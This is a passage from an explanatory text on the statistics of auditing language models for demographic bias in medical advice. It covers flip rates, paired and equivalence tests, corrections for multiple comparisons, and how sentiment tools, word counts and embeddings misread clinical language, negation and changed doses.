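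Re-running a prompt measures only random variation in the output, but any change in wording may also affect the output. *Compared to What?* tested 24 combinations of edit, triage question and model, where the edits changed the patient's gender or the style of the text. In 14 of them, the edit changed the output more than re-running did, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was not significantly larger than that of a harmless paraphrase.

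The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the demographic edit. For one triage question, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5 to 60 per cent. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

### What a flip rate can hide

A model can be unfair even if its flip rate is no higher than the noise floor. Suppose a model refers a man to a specialist in 20 per cent of runs and an otherwise identical woman in 10 per cent. Two runs for the man will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time, and two runs for the woman 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent. One run for each will disagree 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent of the time. This flip rate is below the man's noise floor of 32 per cent, even though the model refers the woman half as often.

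Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general relationship:

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{f_M + f_W}{2} + (p_M - p_W)^2$$

Here $f_M$ and $f_W$ are the noise floors for the man and the woman, and $p_M$ and $p_W$ are the probabilities of referral. In the example, the average floor is 25 per cent and the bias adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, because squaring makes a small difference much smaller.

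Counting the flips in each direction works much better. In 300 such cases, the model would refer only the man about 54 times and only the woman about 24 times. If sex made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test, which compares them, gives a P value of about .001. The test can still miss bias that favours men in some cases and women in others, because the opposite effects cancel out.

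Setting the temperature to zero removed the noise for three of the four models that Bellibatlu's team ran on their own computer, but repeated answers from a model on a commercial server still differed in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. A lower temperature also changes the behaviour under test. A model that normally refers 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women with the same symptoms might then refer every man and no woman. If the rates were 90 and 60 per cent, it might refer everyone, and the gap would disappear. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A test should use the same temperature setting that will be used for patients.

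### Comparing the two versions of each case

Scores vary between cases as well as between runs. Instructions for a minor rash will sound more cheerful than instructions for cancer, whoever the patient is. In this invented example, the cases differ far more than the patients do:

| Case | Polarity for the man | Polarity for the woman | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor rash | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
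| Pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cancer | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.04 |

A test that treats the men's and women's scores as two unrelated groups finds no significant difference (P = .85), because the gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the spread within each group. A paired test on the same data uses only the last column, where the woman's score is lower every time, and gives P = .035.

Hanna and colleagues wrote four versions of each of their 100 hospital encounters, so their data suited a paired test. But they compared the versions with one-way ANOVA and the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treat the four groups as unrelated patients. A repeated-measures ANOVA would have accounted for which versions came from the same encounter. With only two versions, it is equivalent to a paired t-test, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out.

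### What 100 patients can reveal

The minimum detectable difference shows how much the lost pairing matters. It is the smallest true difference that a study would usually find, where "usually" conventionally means 80 per cent of the time. For two unrelated groups of $n$ texts, it is

$$2.80 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors at which a result becomes significant, and 0.84, the extra margin that lets 80 per cent of studies get that far. With 100 texts per group, the result is 2.80 × 0.141, or about 0.40 standard deviations.

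For a paired test, the formula is

$$2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{with } s = \sigma\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores. The more closely the versions agree about which cases sound cheerful and which sound grim, the smaller $s$ becomes:

| Test with 100 texts per group | Minimum detectable difference |
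| --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 0.40 standard deviations |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 0.28 standard deviations |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 0.18 standard deviations |

If the polarity of discharge instructions had a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), a gap of 0.40 standard deviations would equal 0.02, about twice the largest gap in Hanna's 2023 pilot.

Hanna's published statistics allow a rough estimate of the correlation in the data. When the same cases appear in every group and race has no effect, an unpaired F averages about 1 minus the correlation. The four F values for subjectivity average 0.35, which suggests a correlation of about 0.65. The H values for polarity average 2.2, compared with an expected 3 for unrelated groups, which suggests a correlation of about 0.25. Eight statistics are too few for a precise estimate, but if the correlations are in this range, a paired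 comparison of two groups could have detected differences of about 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations.

Detecting much smaller differences takes many more cases. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, an unpaired test needs 1,568 texts per group, while a paired test with a correlation of 0.8 needs 314 cases.

Running each version several times also helps, up to a point. In an example by Miller with 198 test questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But even an unlimited number of answers would only lower it to 6.6, because the rest of the variation comes from the choice of questions.

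### Counting texts instead of words

All these formulas assume that the $n$ observations are independent, but the words within a text are not. Suppose a model writes 100 discharge instructions of 250 words for each sex, and "adherence" appears 40 times for men and 20 times for women. A χ² test that treats the 25,000 words in each group as independent gives P = .01. But if each text that uses the word uses it five times, the word appears in only eight texts for men and four for women. Comparing eight texts in 100 with four in 100 gives P = .37.

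The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per text and compare those numbers. Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, did this for news articles that models wrote from real headlines. For each article, they calculated the share of gendered words that referred to men or to women and compared it with the share in the original article. They then averaged the gaps, so their margin of error depends on the number of articles.

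Repeated runs of the same case are not independent either. Bellibatlu's 4,320 comparisons came from only 16 cases, so the researchers calculated their margin of error by resampling whole cases. This gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.6 to 11.7 per cent for the noise floor. Treating every comparison as independent would have given an interval of 7.8 to 9.5 per cent, less than a third as wide.

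The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. In a reading test Miller analysed, many questions shared a passage, and the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Dependence can also make a test miss a real difference. Hanna's word-frequency test was too conservative because the shared cases made the four groups more alike than independent groups would be.

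### Significant but possibly trivial

A very large study has the opposite problem to Hanna's, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Kondrup and Imouza scored each of their 42,000 answers for medical emergency as well as readability. Answers to White patients scored 0.0041 higher for emergency than answers to Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, the largest difference between ethnic groups. This difference was statistically significant, and the researchers describe the lower scores as a possible cause for concern.

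With about 6,000 answers per group, a difference of 0.036 standard deviations is enough to be statistically significant in a standard test. At that size, a random answer from the higher-scoring group would score above a random answer from the other group about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The actual difference may be larger, but Kondrup and Imouza report neither the standard deviation nor the scale of the score. If the score were the share of answers that mention an emergency, a difference of 0.0041 would be one answer in 244.

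Small systematic flaws matter more in a study this large. Each patient profile had its own set of questions, so slightly more urgent questions for one group could produce a gap of this size. Collecting more answers to the same questions would make the gap more statistically significant without correcting the difference in urgency.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Seven ethnic groups form 21 pairs, so testing every pair on a single measure at the 5% level will produce about one significant difference by chance, on average. Kondrup and Imouza compared the groups on many measures but don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

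Two methods are less strict than the Bonferroni correction that Hanna's team used. In this invented test of five measures, the P values run from smallest to largest:

| Measure | P value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarity | .004 | .0100 | .01 |
| Reading grade | .011 | .0125 | .02 |
| Length | .020 | .0167 | .03 |
| Subjectivity | .045 | .0250 | .04 |
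| Named entities | .400 | .0500 | .05 |

Holm's method divides .05 by the number of tests that remain, so the thresholds are .05/5, .05/4 and so on. The researcher compares each P value with its threshold, starting with the smallest, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here the first is length, so only the two results before it, polarity and reading grade, are significant. Like Bonferroni's method, Holm's keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5 per cent or less. Bonferroni's method uses a threshold of .01 for all five tests and would have accepted only polarity.

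The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The researcher orders the five P values from smallest to largest and compares them with thresholds of .05 × 1/5, .05 × 2/5 and so on. The largest P value that is at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. This method makes the list of significant results longer. Without any correction, subjectivity would also count as significant.

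Holm's method suits a final test of a few measures, where one false positive could mislead a hospital. When a researcher is searching through thousands of words and can accept a few false positives, controlling the false discovery rate is a better fit. Both methods work only if the researcher includes every comparison made. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, therefore applies them to all the comparisons it runs, not just those a user might choose to report. The correction can change a study's conclusion. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had a P value below .05, but none remained significant after controlling the false discovery rate.

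### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result can mean that the groups are alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test helps distinguish the two. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then checks whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. The interval is 90 per cent because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5 per cent each, one for each end of the margin.

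Four invented studies of polarity, with a margin of ±0.02, show the possible outcomes:

| Difference | 90 per cent interval | Significant? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | −0.015 to 0.025 | No | No | Too little data to tell |
| 0.005 | −0.005 to 0.015 | No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 0.005 | 0.003 to 0.007 | Yes | Yes | Real, but too small to matter |
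| 0.040 | 0.027 to 0.053 | Yes | No | Real, and large enough to matter |

A conventional significance test can't distinguish the first study from the second, or the third from the fourth. Hanna's study might well have fallen in the first row. With 100 unpaired texts per group, the interval extends 0.23 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so the study could not have shown equivalence within any narrower margin.

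The conclusion depends on the margin, so the researcher should fix it before seeing the results. Researchers have some basis for choosing a margin for clinical scores. Young and Matthews used one point on the ten-point pain scale, half the change that counts as clinically important for patients with chronic pain, and also reported stricter margins. Nobody has established how large a gap in polarity a patient would notice, so any margin for polarity is partly a guess.

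### Equal averages, different spread

All the tests of scores so far compare averages or typical values, so they can miss a difference in spread. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which Huang and colleagues used for tone, can detect one. Suppose a model answers each patient four times, with these sentiment scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
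| Man | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Woman | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

When both sets have the same number of scores, we can calculate the distance by sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the gaps within the pairs. Here the distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0.3)/4 = 0.15.

Huang's definition, which averages over cut-offs, gives the same answer. For any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.4, all of the man's scores but only three quarters of the woman's are above it, a gap of 0.25. For any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9, a quarter of the woman's scores and none of the man's are above it, again a gap of 0.25. At all other cut-offs the shares are equal, so the average gap over the whole scale is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15.

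Two batches of answers to the same prompt will usually be some distance apart, because a distance can't be negative and so random differences don't average out to zero. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two batches of 100 would be about 0.04 apart on average, and two batches of 1,000 about 0.01. The distance of 0.13 that Huang's team found between bakers and accountants, with 1,000 texts each, is far more than chance would produce, but a distance of 0.15 between two sets of four scores could easily be chance. A researcher can measure the distance due to chance directly by running the same prompt in two batches and calculating the distance between them.

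Pooling all the cases can again hide differences. If a man scores 0.8 and a woman 0.2 in one case, and the scores are reversed in the next, the pooled scores for men and women are identical and the distance between them is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculated the distance for each pair of prompts and averaged the results, which would give 0.6 in this example. This method needs many runs of each version of a prompt, because with only one answer per version, as in Hanna's study, the distance within a pair could be due entirely to chance.

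## How sentiment tools misread medical language

Many of the words that sentiment programs take from reviews and social media mean something else in medicine. For example, "positive" means favorable when it describes a review, but a positive cancer test is bad news. As a result, two groups of patients can get different sentiment scores even when the tone of their texts is the same.

### Words that change meaning

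Elbers, La and colleagues (2023), in *Sentiment analysis of medical record notes for lung cancer patients*, asked three doctors and two nurses with long experience of cancer care to rescore words from a general sentiment list on a scale from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). The clinicians gave "positive" an average of 5.6, compared with 7.8 on the original list, and "negative" 5.8, compared with 2.4. They therefore rated "negative" slightly happier than "positive".

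Very common words cause trouble too. Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019), in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*, ran six sentiment tools on 793,725 notes about intensive care patients. One tool's word list scores these frequent words as follows:

| Word | Score on the list | Uses in the notes | What it often means there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| patient | positive | 588,213 | The person in the bed |
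| right | positive | 383,482 | A side of the body |
| support | positive | 325,814 | A ventilator, or comfort for the family |
| soft | positive | 290,426 | How the abdomen feels |
| bs | negative | 259,638 | Breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar |

"Patient" is presumably positive because the list includes it as an adjective, as in "a patient teacher". Weissman and colleagues suspect that "bs" is negative because it is a vulgar abbreviation in online reviews.

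Sentiment tools can also misread phrases. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, point out that "no further deterioration" is reassuring and that "patient comfortable" may refer to end-of-life care.

Some of these errors cancel out in a test with counterfactual pairs. If the rash is on the right arm in both versions, "right" raises both scores equally. The errors matter when a model uses a misread word more often for one group. In Rickman's study of care records, Gemma's summaries contained "patient" 210 times for women and 86 times for men. A tool with the word list above would have counted the extra uses as positive language about women.

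### Illness and attitude in one score

Words for illness are a bigger problem, because they sound negative whatever the writer thinks of the patient. Weissman and colleagues contrast "cardiac arrest", a medical fact, with a note that calls a patient "unpleasant and uncooperative". Both lower the sentiment score, but only the note reveals the writer's attitude to the patient. *Sentiment analysis of clinical narratives* (Denecke and Reichenpfader, 2023) similarly distinguishes rational sentiment, as in "the tumor is malignant", from emotional sentiment.

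A sentiment score can even rank a caring sentence below a dismissive one. With the invented VADER-style word scores from the earlier discharge instruction, "Your severe pain needs treatment today" totals −4.0, for a compound score of −0.72, while "You look good, so stop calling us" totals 2.0, for a compound score of 0.46.

Most of the negative language in real clinical letters seems to describe illness. *Using natural language processing to explore differences in healthcare professionals' language* (Mashuk, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 letters by neurologists and psychologists about functional neurological disorder, which causes symptoms such as seizures or paralysis without structural damage to the brain. Patients with this condition often meet disbelief. A clinical psychologist reviewed the phrases that contributed most to the letters' sentiment scores. Many of the negative phrases,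 such as "poor sleep" and "frequent attacks", described the patient's condition, while a smaller number, such as "attention seeking", judged the patient.

Some researchers nevertheless treat the sentiment score as a measure of attitude. *Relationship between the sentiment of nursing notes and one-year mortality* (2025) links the polarity of nursing notes to the survival of elderly patients with sepsis. A simple explanation is that nurses use more words for illness when patients are sicker. The paper suggests a more complicated one, that a carer's positive attitude builds trust, which helps patients follow their treatment and recover.

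A result that Martin-Loeches and Cai cite supports the simpler explanation. In a study of 27,477 intensive care patients, researchers added the polarity of nursing notes to a model that already included a severity score. The original model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 80.9 per cent of the time, and adding polarity raised this to 81.9 per cent. Most of the information polarity gave about survival was therefore already in the severity score.

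Both inputs in a counterfactual pair describe the same illness, but the model can still describe it more fully for one group, as Gemma did in its summaries of men.

### Do the tools agree with each other?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. One check is whether different tools give similar results for the same texts. Weissman and colleagues calculated what share of the sentiment in each patient's daily notes was positive. The median was 71 per cent with one tool and 9 per cent with another.

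The tools also differed on which notes were more positive. Pattern, the source of TextBlob's method, correlated at 0.33 with sentimentr, another word-list tool that adjusts for words like "very" and "not". Both correlated at only 0.09 with CoreNLP, a trained classifier. One reason may be that the word lists covered so few of the words in the notes, a median of 5.4 to 20.1 per cent depending on the list. Most of the tools also tended to score notes as slightly more positive on days when patients reported more pain.

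### Do they agree with people?

Human labels provide a more direct check. Morsy, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes*, used several tools to label 16,447 hospital notes about patients with mental health diagnoses. Two people, one with clinical expertise, labelled 165 of the notes by how a patient would probably feel on reading them. In the table below, ClinSent is a word list made for clinical notes, and Mistral 7B is a small language model that the team prompted to label the notes from the patient's perspective.

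| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextBlob | 39% | 60% | 1% | 0.23 |
| VADER | 54% | 1% | 45% | 0.23 |
| ClinSent | 59% | 18% | 23% | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 71% | 19% | 0.37 |
| People (165 notes) | 4% | 60% | 36% | – |

A researcher using TextBlob would conclude that hardly any of these notes were negative, while one using VADER would conclude that nearly half were.

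The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy. For negative notes, precision is the share of the tool's "negative" labels that match the human label. Recall is the share of the notes that people labelled negative that the tool also labelled negative. Then:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Morsy and colleagues calculated this for each of the three labels and averaged the results, so the few positive notes count as much as the many neutral ones.

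A program that ignored the text and always answered "neutral" would get an average F1 of 0.25 on the 165 notes. Its precision for neutral would be 0.60 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.60 × 1/1.60 = 0.75, and its F1 for the other two labels would be zero. All three word-list tools scored slightly below 0.25, though their margins of error include it. The comparison is approximate because the published F1 scores use only the 144 notes on which both people agreed. Mistral, a small model, scored only a little higher. The much larger models of late 2026 would probably agree with people more often.

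VADER did better on the letters about functional neurological disorder. The clinical psychologist labelled about 100 of them without seeing VADER's labels, and the two sets of labels matched 61 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have matched about 33 per cent, since Mashuk and colleagues had chosen nearly equal numbers of letters that VADER had labelled positive, neutral and negative. Nine letters had opposite labels, and the psychologist had labelled eight of those "negative". Because only one expert labelled the letters, the study can't show how often two experts would agree.

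VADER's errors may also depend on the type of text. Neurologists wrote 30 of the 39 letters with mismatched labels (77 per cent), compared with 63 per cent of all letters in the study. Mashuk and colleagues suggest that medical, problem-focused language is harder for VADER to classify. If a language model used more medical language for one group of patients, VADER could be less accurate for that group.

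Denecke and Reichenpfader reviewed 29 studies that applied sentiment analysis to clinical notes, and only five had tested how well it worked. The evidence also comes mainly from text that clinicians wrote. Chatbots use fewer abbreviations and more everyday words, so the tools may be more accurate on their answers. But those answers still have to name illnesses and symptoms, which the tools may misread.

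### Long answers crowd at the ends of VADER's scale

VADER has an additional problem with long texts, because its formula squeezes large totals close together. A total of 10 gives 10/√(100 + 15) = 0.93, and a total of 20 gives 20/√(400 + 15) = 0.98:

| Total of the word scores | Compound score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.995 |

Suppose the total is 20 for a man's answer and 10 for a woman's. Their compound scores differ by only 0.05, while those of two nearly neutral answers with totals of 1 and −1 differ by 0.50. A small difference in totals between nearly neutral answers can therefore change the compound score ten times as much as a large difference between strongly positive ones.

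The formula also makes neutral scores rare. Researchers usually call a text neutral if its compound score is between −0.05 and 0.05, which requires its word scores to total between −0.19 and 0.19. The word "good" alone adds 1.9 to that total. This probably explains why VADER labelled only 1 per cent of Morsy's notes neutral, while TextBlob, which averages its word scores, labelled 60 per cent neutral.

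Researchers still apply the formula to whole texts written by language models. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), for example, used it to score the reasons models gave for their positions on transport policy. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids most of the crowding.

### Tools built for clinical notes

A sentiment tool built for medical vocabulary should make fewer mistakes. *Negativity and Positivity in the ICU* introduced two such tools: a list of 175 phrases that clinicians agreed on and a classifier trained on labelled notes. On 1,493 labelled fragments of notes, their scores correlated with the human labels at 0.62 to 0.84, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for three popular general tools.

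The phrase list did much worse in an independent test. Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, asked five clinicians whether the writer of each of 300 notes believed the patient was improving or deteriorating. The clinicians often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.19 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). All five gave the same answer for only 32 notes, 17 of them written by physicians. On those 17, the phrase list was right 35 per cent of the time and language models trained on medical text were right 82 per cent of the time. On the 46 physicians' notes where at least four clinicians agreed, the figures were 28 and 76 per cent. The samples are small, but Morsy and colleagues also found that ClinSent, which seems to be the same phrase list, did no better than TextBlob.

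Better clinical sentiment tools would not solve the problem for bias research. Nagoor's clinicians judged whether the writer thought the patient was getting better. A tool that matched their answers perfectly would measure the patient's expected progress, so it would still score a kind note about a dying patient as negative.

The weak correlations of the general tools also affect studies that found no difference. If a tool's errors are unrelated to the patient's group, then, measured in standard deviations:

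$$\text{gap in scores} = r \times \text{gap in tone}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the score and the true tone. The HIV study by Hanna and colleagues could usually detect a gap in scores of about 0.40 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.46, the true gap in tone would have to be 0.40/0.46 = 0.87 standard deviations to produce that. With a correlation of 0.28, it would have to be 1.43. These correlations come from intensive care notes, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that even a large difference in tone could have gone unnoticed.

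### Bias inside the tool

A sentiment tool can itself be biased. In an early audit, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 entries to a competition for scoring emotion in tweets. They generated 8,640 sentences from templates, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". The emotion is equally strong in both, so the scores should be the same.

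For each type of emotion, about 75 to 86 per cent of the systems gave consistently higher scores to one gender. The average differences were no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference reached 0.34 for one pair of sentences. Bias by race was more widespread but smaller. Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a sentence was, 29 gave lower scores to sentences with African American names than to those with European American names, typically by about 0.01.

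These systems are old, but a difference of 0.01 can matter because bias tests often look for differences of that size. In the 2023 pilot by Hanna and colleagues, the largest gap in polarity between racial groups was 0.01, on a scale twice as wide as the audit's. They used a different tool, so the audit doesn't explain their result, but a biased tool could easily produce one like it.

Even a fixed word list can be biased. Suppose a list scores "black" at −0.2, because of phrases like "a black mood", and doesn't include "Asian". If a discharge instruction contains 19 other listed words with an average polarity of 0.15, adding "Black" once lowers the average to 0.13, while adding "Asian" leaves it unchanged.

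### Scoring the swapped texts first

Researchers can check a sentiment tool for this kind of bias before using it. Rickman ran three classifiers on the male and female versions of the care records before any model had summarised them. These versions differed only in gender, so an unbiased tool should have given them the same scores. One classifier, based on a small language model called DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores, and Rickman dropped it. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, showed no significant difference.

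Even so, the scores from the two remaining tools, Regard and SiEBERT, correlated at only 0.09 across the summaries. As the summaries got longer, Regard's scores rose and SiEBERT's fell. For BART's summaries, Regard gave slightly higher scores to men and SiEBERT to women, although Regard's difference narrowly missed significance. Regard measures portrayal rather than overall tone, so the low correlation doesn't prove that either tool is wrong. Both tools rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, and the low correlation makes that agreement more convincing than either result alone.

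The check would be stronger with an equivalence test on the swapped records, using a margin smaller than the gap the researcher wants to detect in the model's answers.

A second check is to swap the gender words in the model's answers too, since a tool may behave differently on a chatbot's prose than on a social worker's notes. Suppose a man's answer scores 0.15 and the matching woman's answer scores 0.12. If the man's answer scores 0.13 after "he" becomes "she", then 0.02 of the 0.03 gap comes from the tool and 0.01 from what the model wrote.

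A tool that gave every text the same score would pass all these checks, so researchers also need human labels to confirm that their tool can detect tone.

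## Differences that word counts cannot see

These two pieces of advice for a patient with chest pain contain the same thirteen words:

- "Go to the emergency department now, do not wait to see your doctor."
- "Wait to see your doctor now, do not go to the emergency department."

The two sentences mean opposite things, but any score based only on word counts is the same for both, however good the lexicon. Each has 19 syllables, so both have a reading ease of 70 and a grade level of 6.7.

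Rules for negation don't necessarily help. VADER checks for a negation up to three words before a listed word, but in the second sentence "not" comes four words before "emergency". If "emergency" is the only listed word, the two scores are still identical. Counting pairs of neighbouring words works slightly better, because one sentence contains "not wait" and the other "not go". But the sentences share ten of their twelve pairs, and a researcher would have to notice "not go" among many thousands of pairs, most of them rare.

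### Six blind spots

The emergency example is extreme, but smaller changes can also get past a word count. All the examples in this table are invented:

| What differs | Answer to the man | Answer to the woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted fact | "Take ibuprofen with food. Stop if your stools turn black." | "Take ibuprofen with food." |
| Vaguer description | "You have a blood clot in your lung." | "You have a problem with your lung." |
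| Timing | "Repeat the blood test in two days." | "Repeat the blood test in two weeks." |
| Order of emphasis | "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads. Most chest pain is harmless." | "Most chest pain is harmless. Call an ambulance if the pain spreads." |
| Rare but decisive word | "The scan shows a shadow. You need a biopsy." | "The scan shows a shadow. You need a check-up." |
| Opposite differences | "Chest pain: come today. Stomach pain: come next week." | "Chest pain: come next week. Stomach pain: come today." |

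Word counts barely change when a model omits a warning. Suppose a model omits one warning from each of 100 answers to women, and a different warning each time. No single word becomes much rarer, and a 250-word answer gets only about 2 per cent shorter. Its sentiment score may even improve, since warnings often contain negative words.

A description can be vaguer without changing the topic. A list of physical health words would count "lung" in both answers, although only the man learns that he has a clot. Rickman's care summaries included real cases, such as "health complications" in place of a woman's diagnoses.

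Word counts miss changes in timing, such as from "days" to "weeks", because both words are common in medical text. Doses are even harder to track because software that deletes punctuation can turn "0.5 mg" into "05 mg", and a sentiment lexicon has no score for either.

Swapping two sentences doesn't change any word counts, but a patient who reads only the first line gets a different message. Reordering can be much more common than a change in tone. *MEDEQUALQA* compared GPT-4.1's reasoning on medical exam questions that differed in the patient's pronouns. Researchers labelled 600 pairs of answers that were less alike than usual, and found reordered reasoning in 488 and a shift in tone in 22. They don't report how often the order changes when the same prompt runs twice, so the pronouns may not be the cause.

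Lists of the most common words, such as the top ten and top fifty that Hanna and colleagues compared, leave out rare words. If "biopsy" appeared in 12 of 100 instructions for men and 2 of 100 for women, a test of that word alone would give P = .006. But a word used 14 times in 50,000 words of text won't be among the fifty most common.

Opposite differences cancel when the researcher pools the cases. In the last row of the table, each patient is told "today" once and "next week" once, so the pooled counts are equal. *Sense and Sensitivity*, which tested triage advice, avoids a similar problem by reporting missed care and unnecessary care separately. One of its five models, DeepSeek-R1, had high rates of both under several conditions, so the average amount of care it recommended could have looked about right.

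### Comparing meanings with embeddings

The usual upgrade from word counts is to compare sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the meaning of a text. A model learns to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Researchers then compare two lists, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

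The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Embeddings can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", which share no words. They are much worse at negation. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared three embedding models on short medical phrases, including these:

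| Pair of phrases | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heart attack" and "Myocardial infarction" | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "Arm" and "Upper extremity" | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

All three models rated the two opposite statements about a tumour as more alike than the two names for a heart attack. The medical model was best at recognising synonyms, but it also gave the opposites the highest scores. Spaanderman and colleagues chose these phrases as illustrations, so the results don't show how often such errors occur. The researchers recommend recording negated findings as fixed categories instead of comparing them by similarity.

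### Why a reversal can score so high

Reversing an instruction usually takes only one or two words, while a faithful restatement may replace nearly all of the original wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this on a small set of test sentences. Reversed sentences shared about 72 per cent of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6 per cent. A similarity score that depends heavily on shared words will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the restatement.

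Frias also audited software that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The software was supposed to flag rewrites whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60, but it missed all 56 changes of meaning that he tried. In an instruction about patients with chest tightness, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96.

Altered quantities and weakened obligations were even harder to detect than negations. Frias compared each kind of harmful change with faithful rewrites, using a second, separately written set of sentences. Altered quantities scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite in 93 per cent of comparisons, obligations weakened from "must" to "should" in 88 per cent, and negations in 56 per cent. These percentages are rough because the set had only 30 harmful changes and ten faithful rewrites.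 For medical advice, they suggest that a changed dose or a softened warning may be especially easy to miss.

A larger test also found that embeddings represent numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. The sentences were about finance, but the same weakness would make it hard to tell "5 mg" from "50 mg".

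Embeddings sometimes contain information about a reversal. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models placed the paraphrase closer to the original in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons. But the best cut-off between "same" and "different" depended on how many words the texts shared, so a fixed cut-off worked badly even with good models.

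Further training may help, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes doing this with sets of sentences that contrast negation and hedging. But any fix needs to be tested on new text. Frias developed a method that combines similarity with word overlap, then tried it on two other sets of sentences. Its accuracy was 75 per cent on one and 53 per cent on the other, where guessing would give 50.

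### Small changes in long answers

Changing one word affects the embedding even less in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants. The original had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to a version that negated the sentence.

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested text-comparison measures on radiology reports. A language model introduced either a dangerous error or a harmless change of wording, and clinicians checked all 400 pairs of reports. One measure, BERTScore, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using context-sensitive embeddings. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, reports with dangerous errors scored 97.3 on average, and harmless rewordings scored 93.0. Errors in size or distance,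 such as a 3 cm mass that became 8 cm, scored 99.1.

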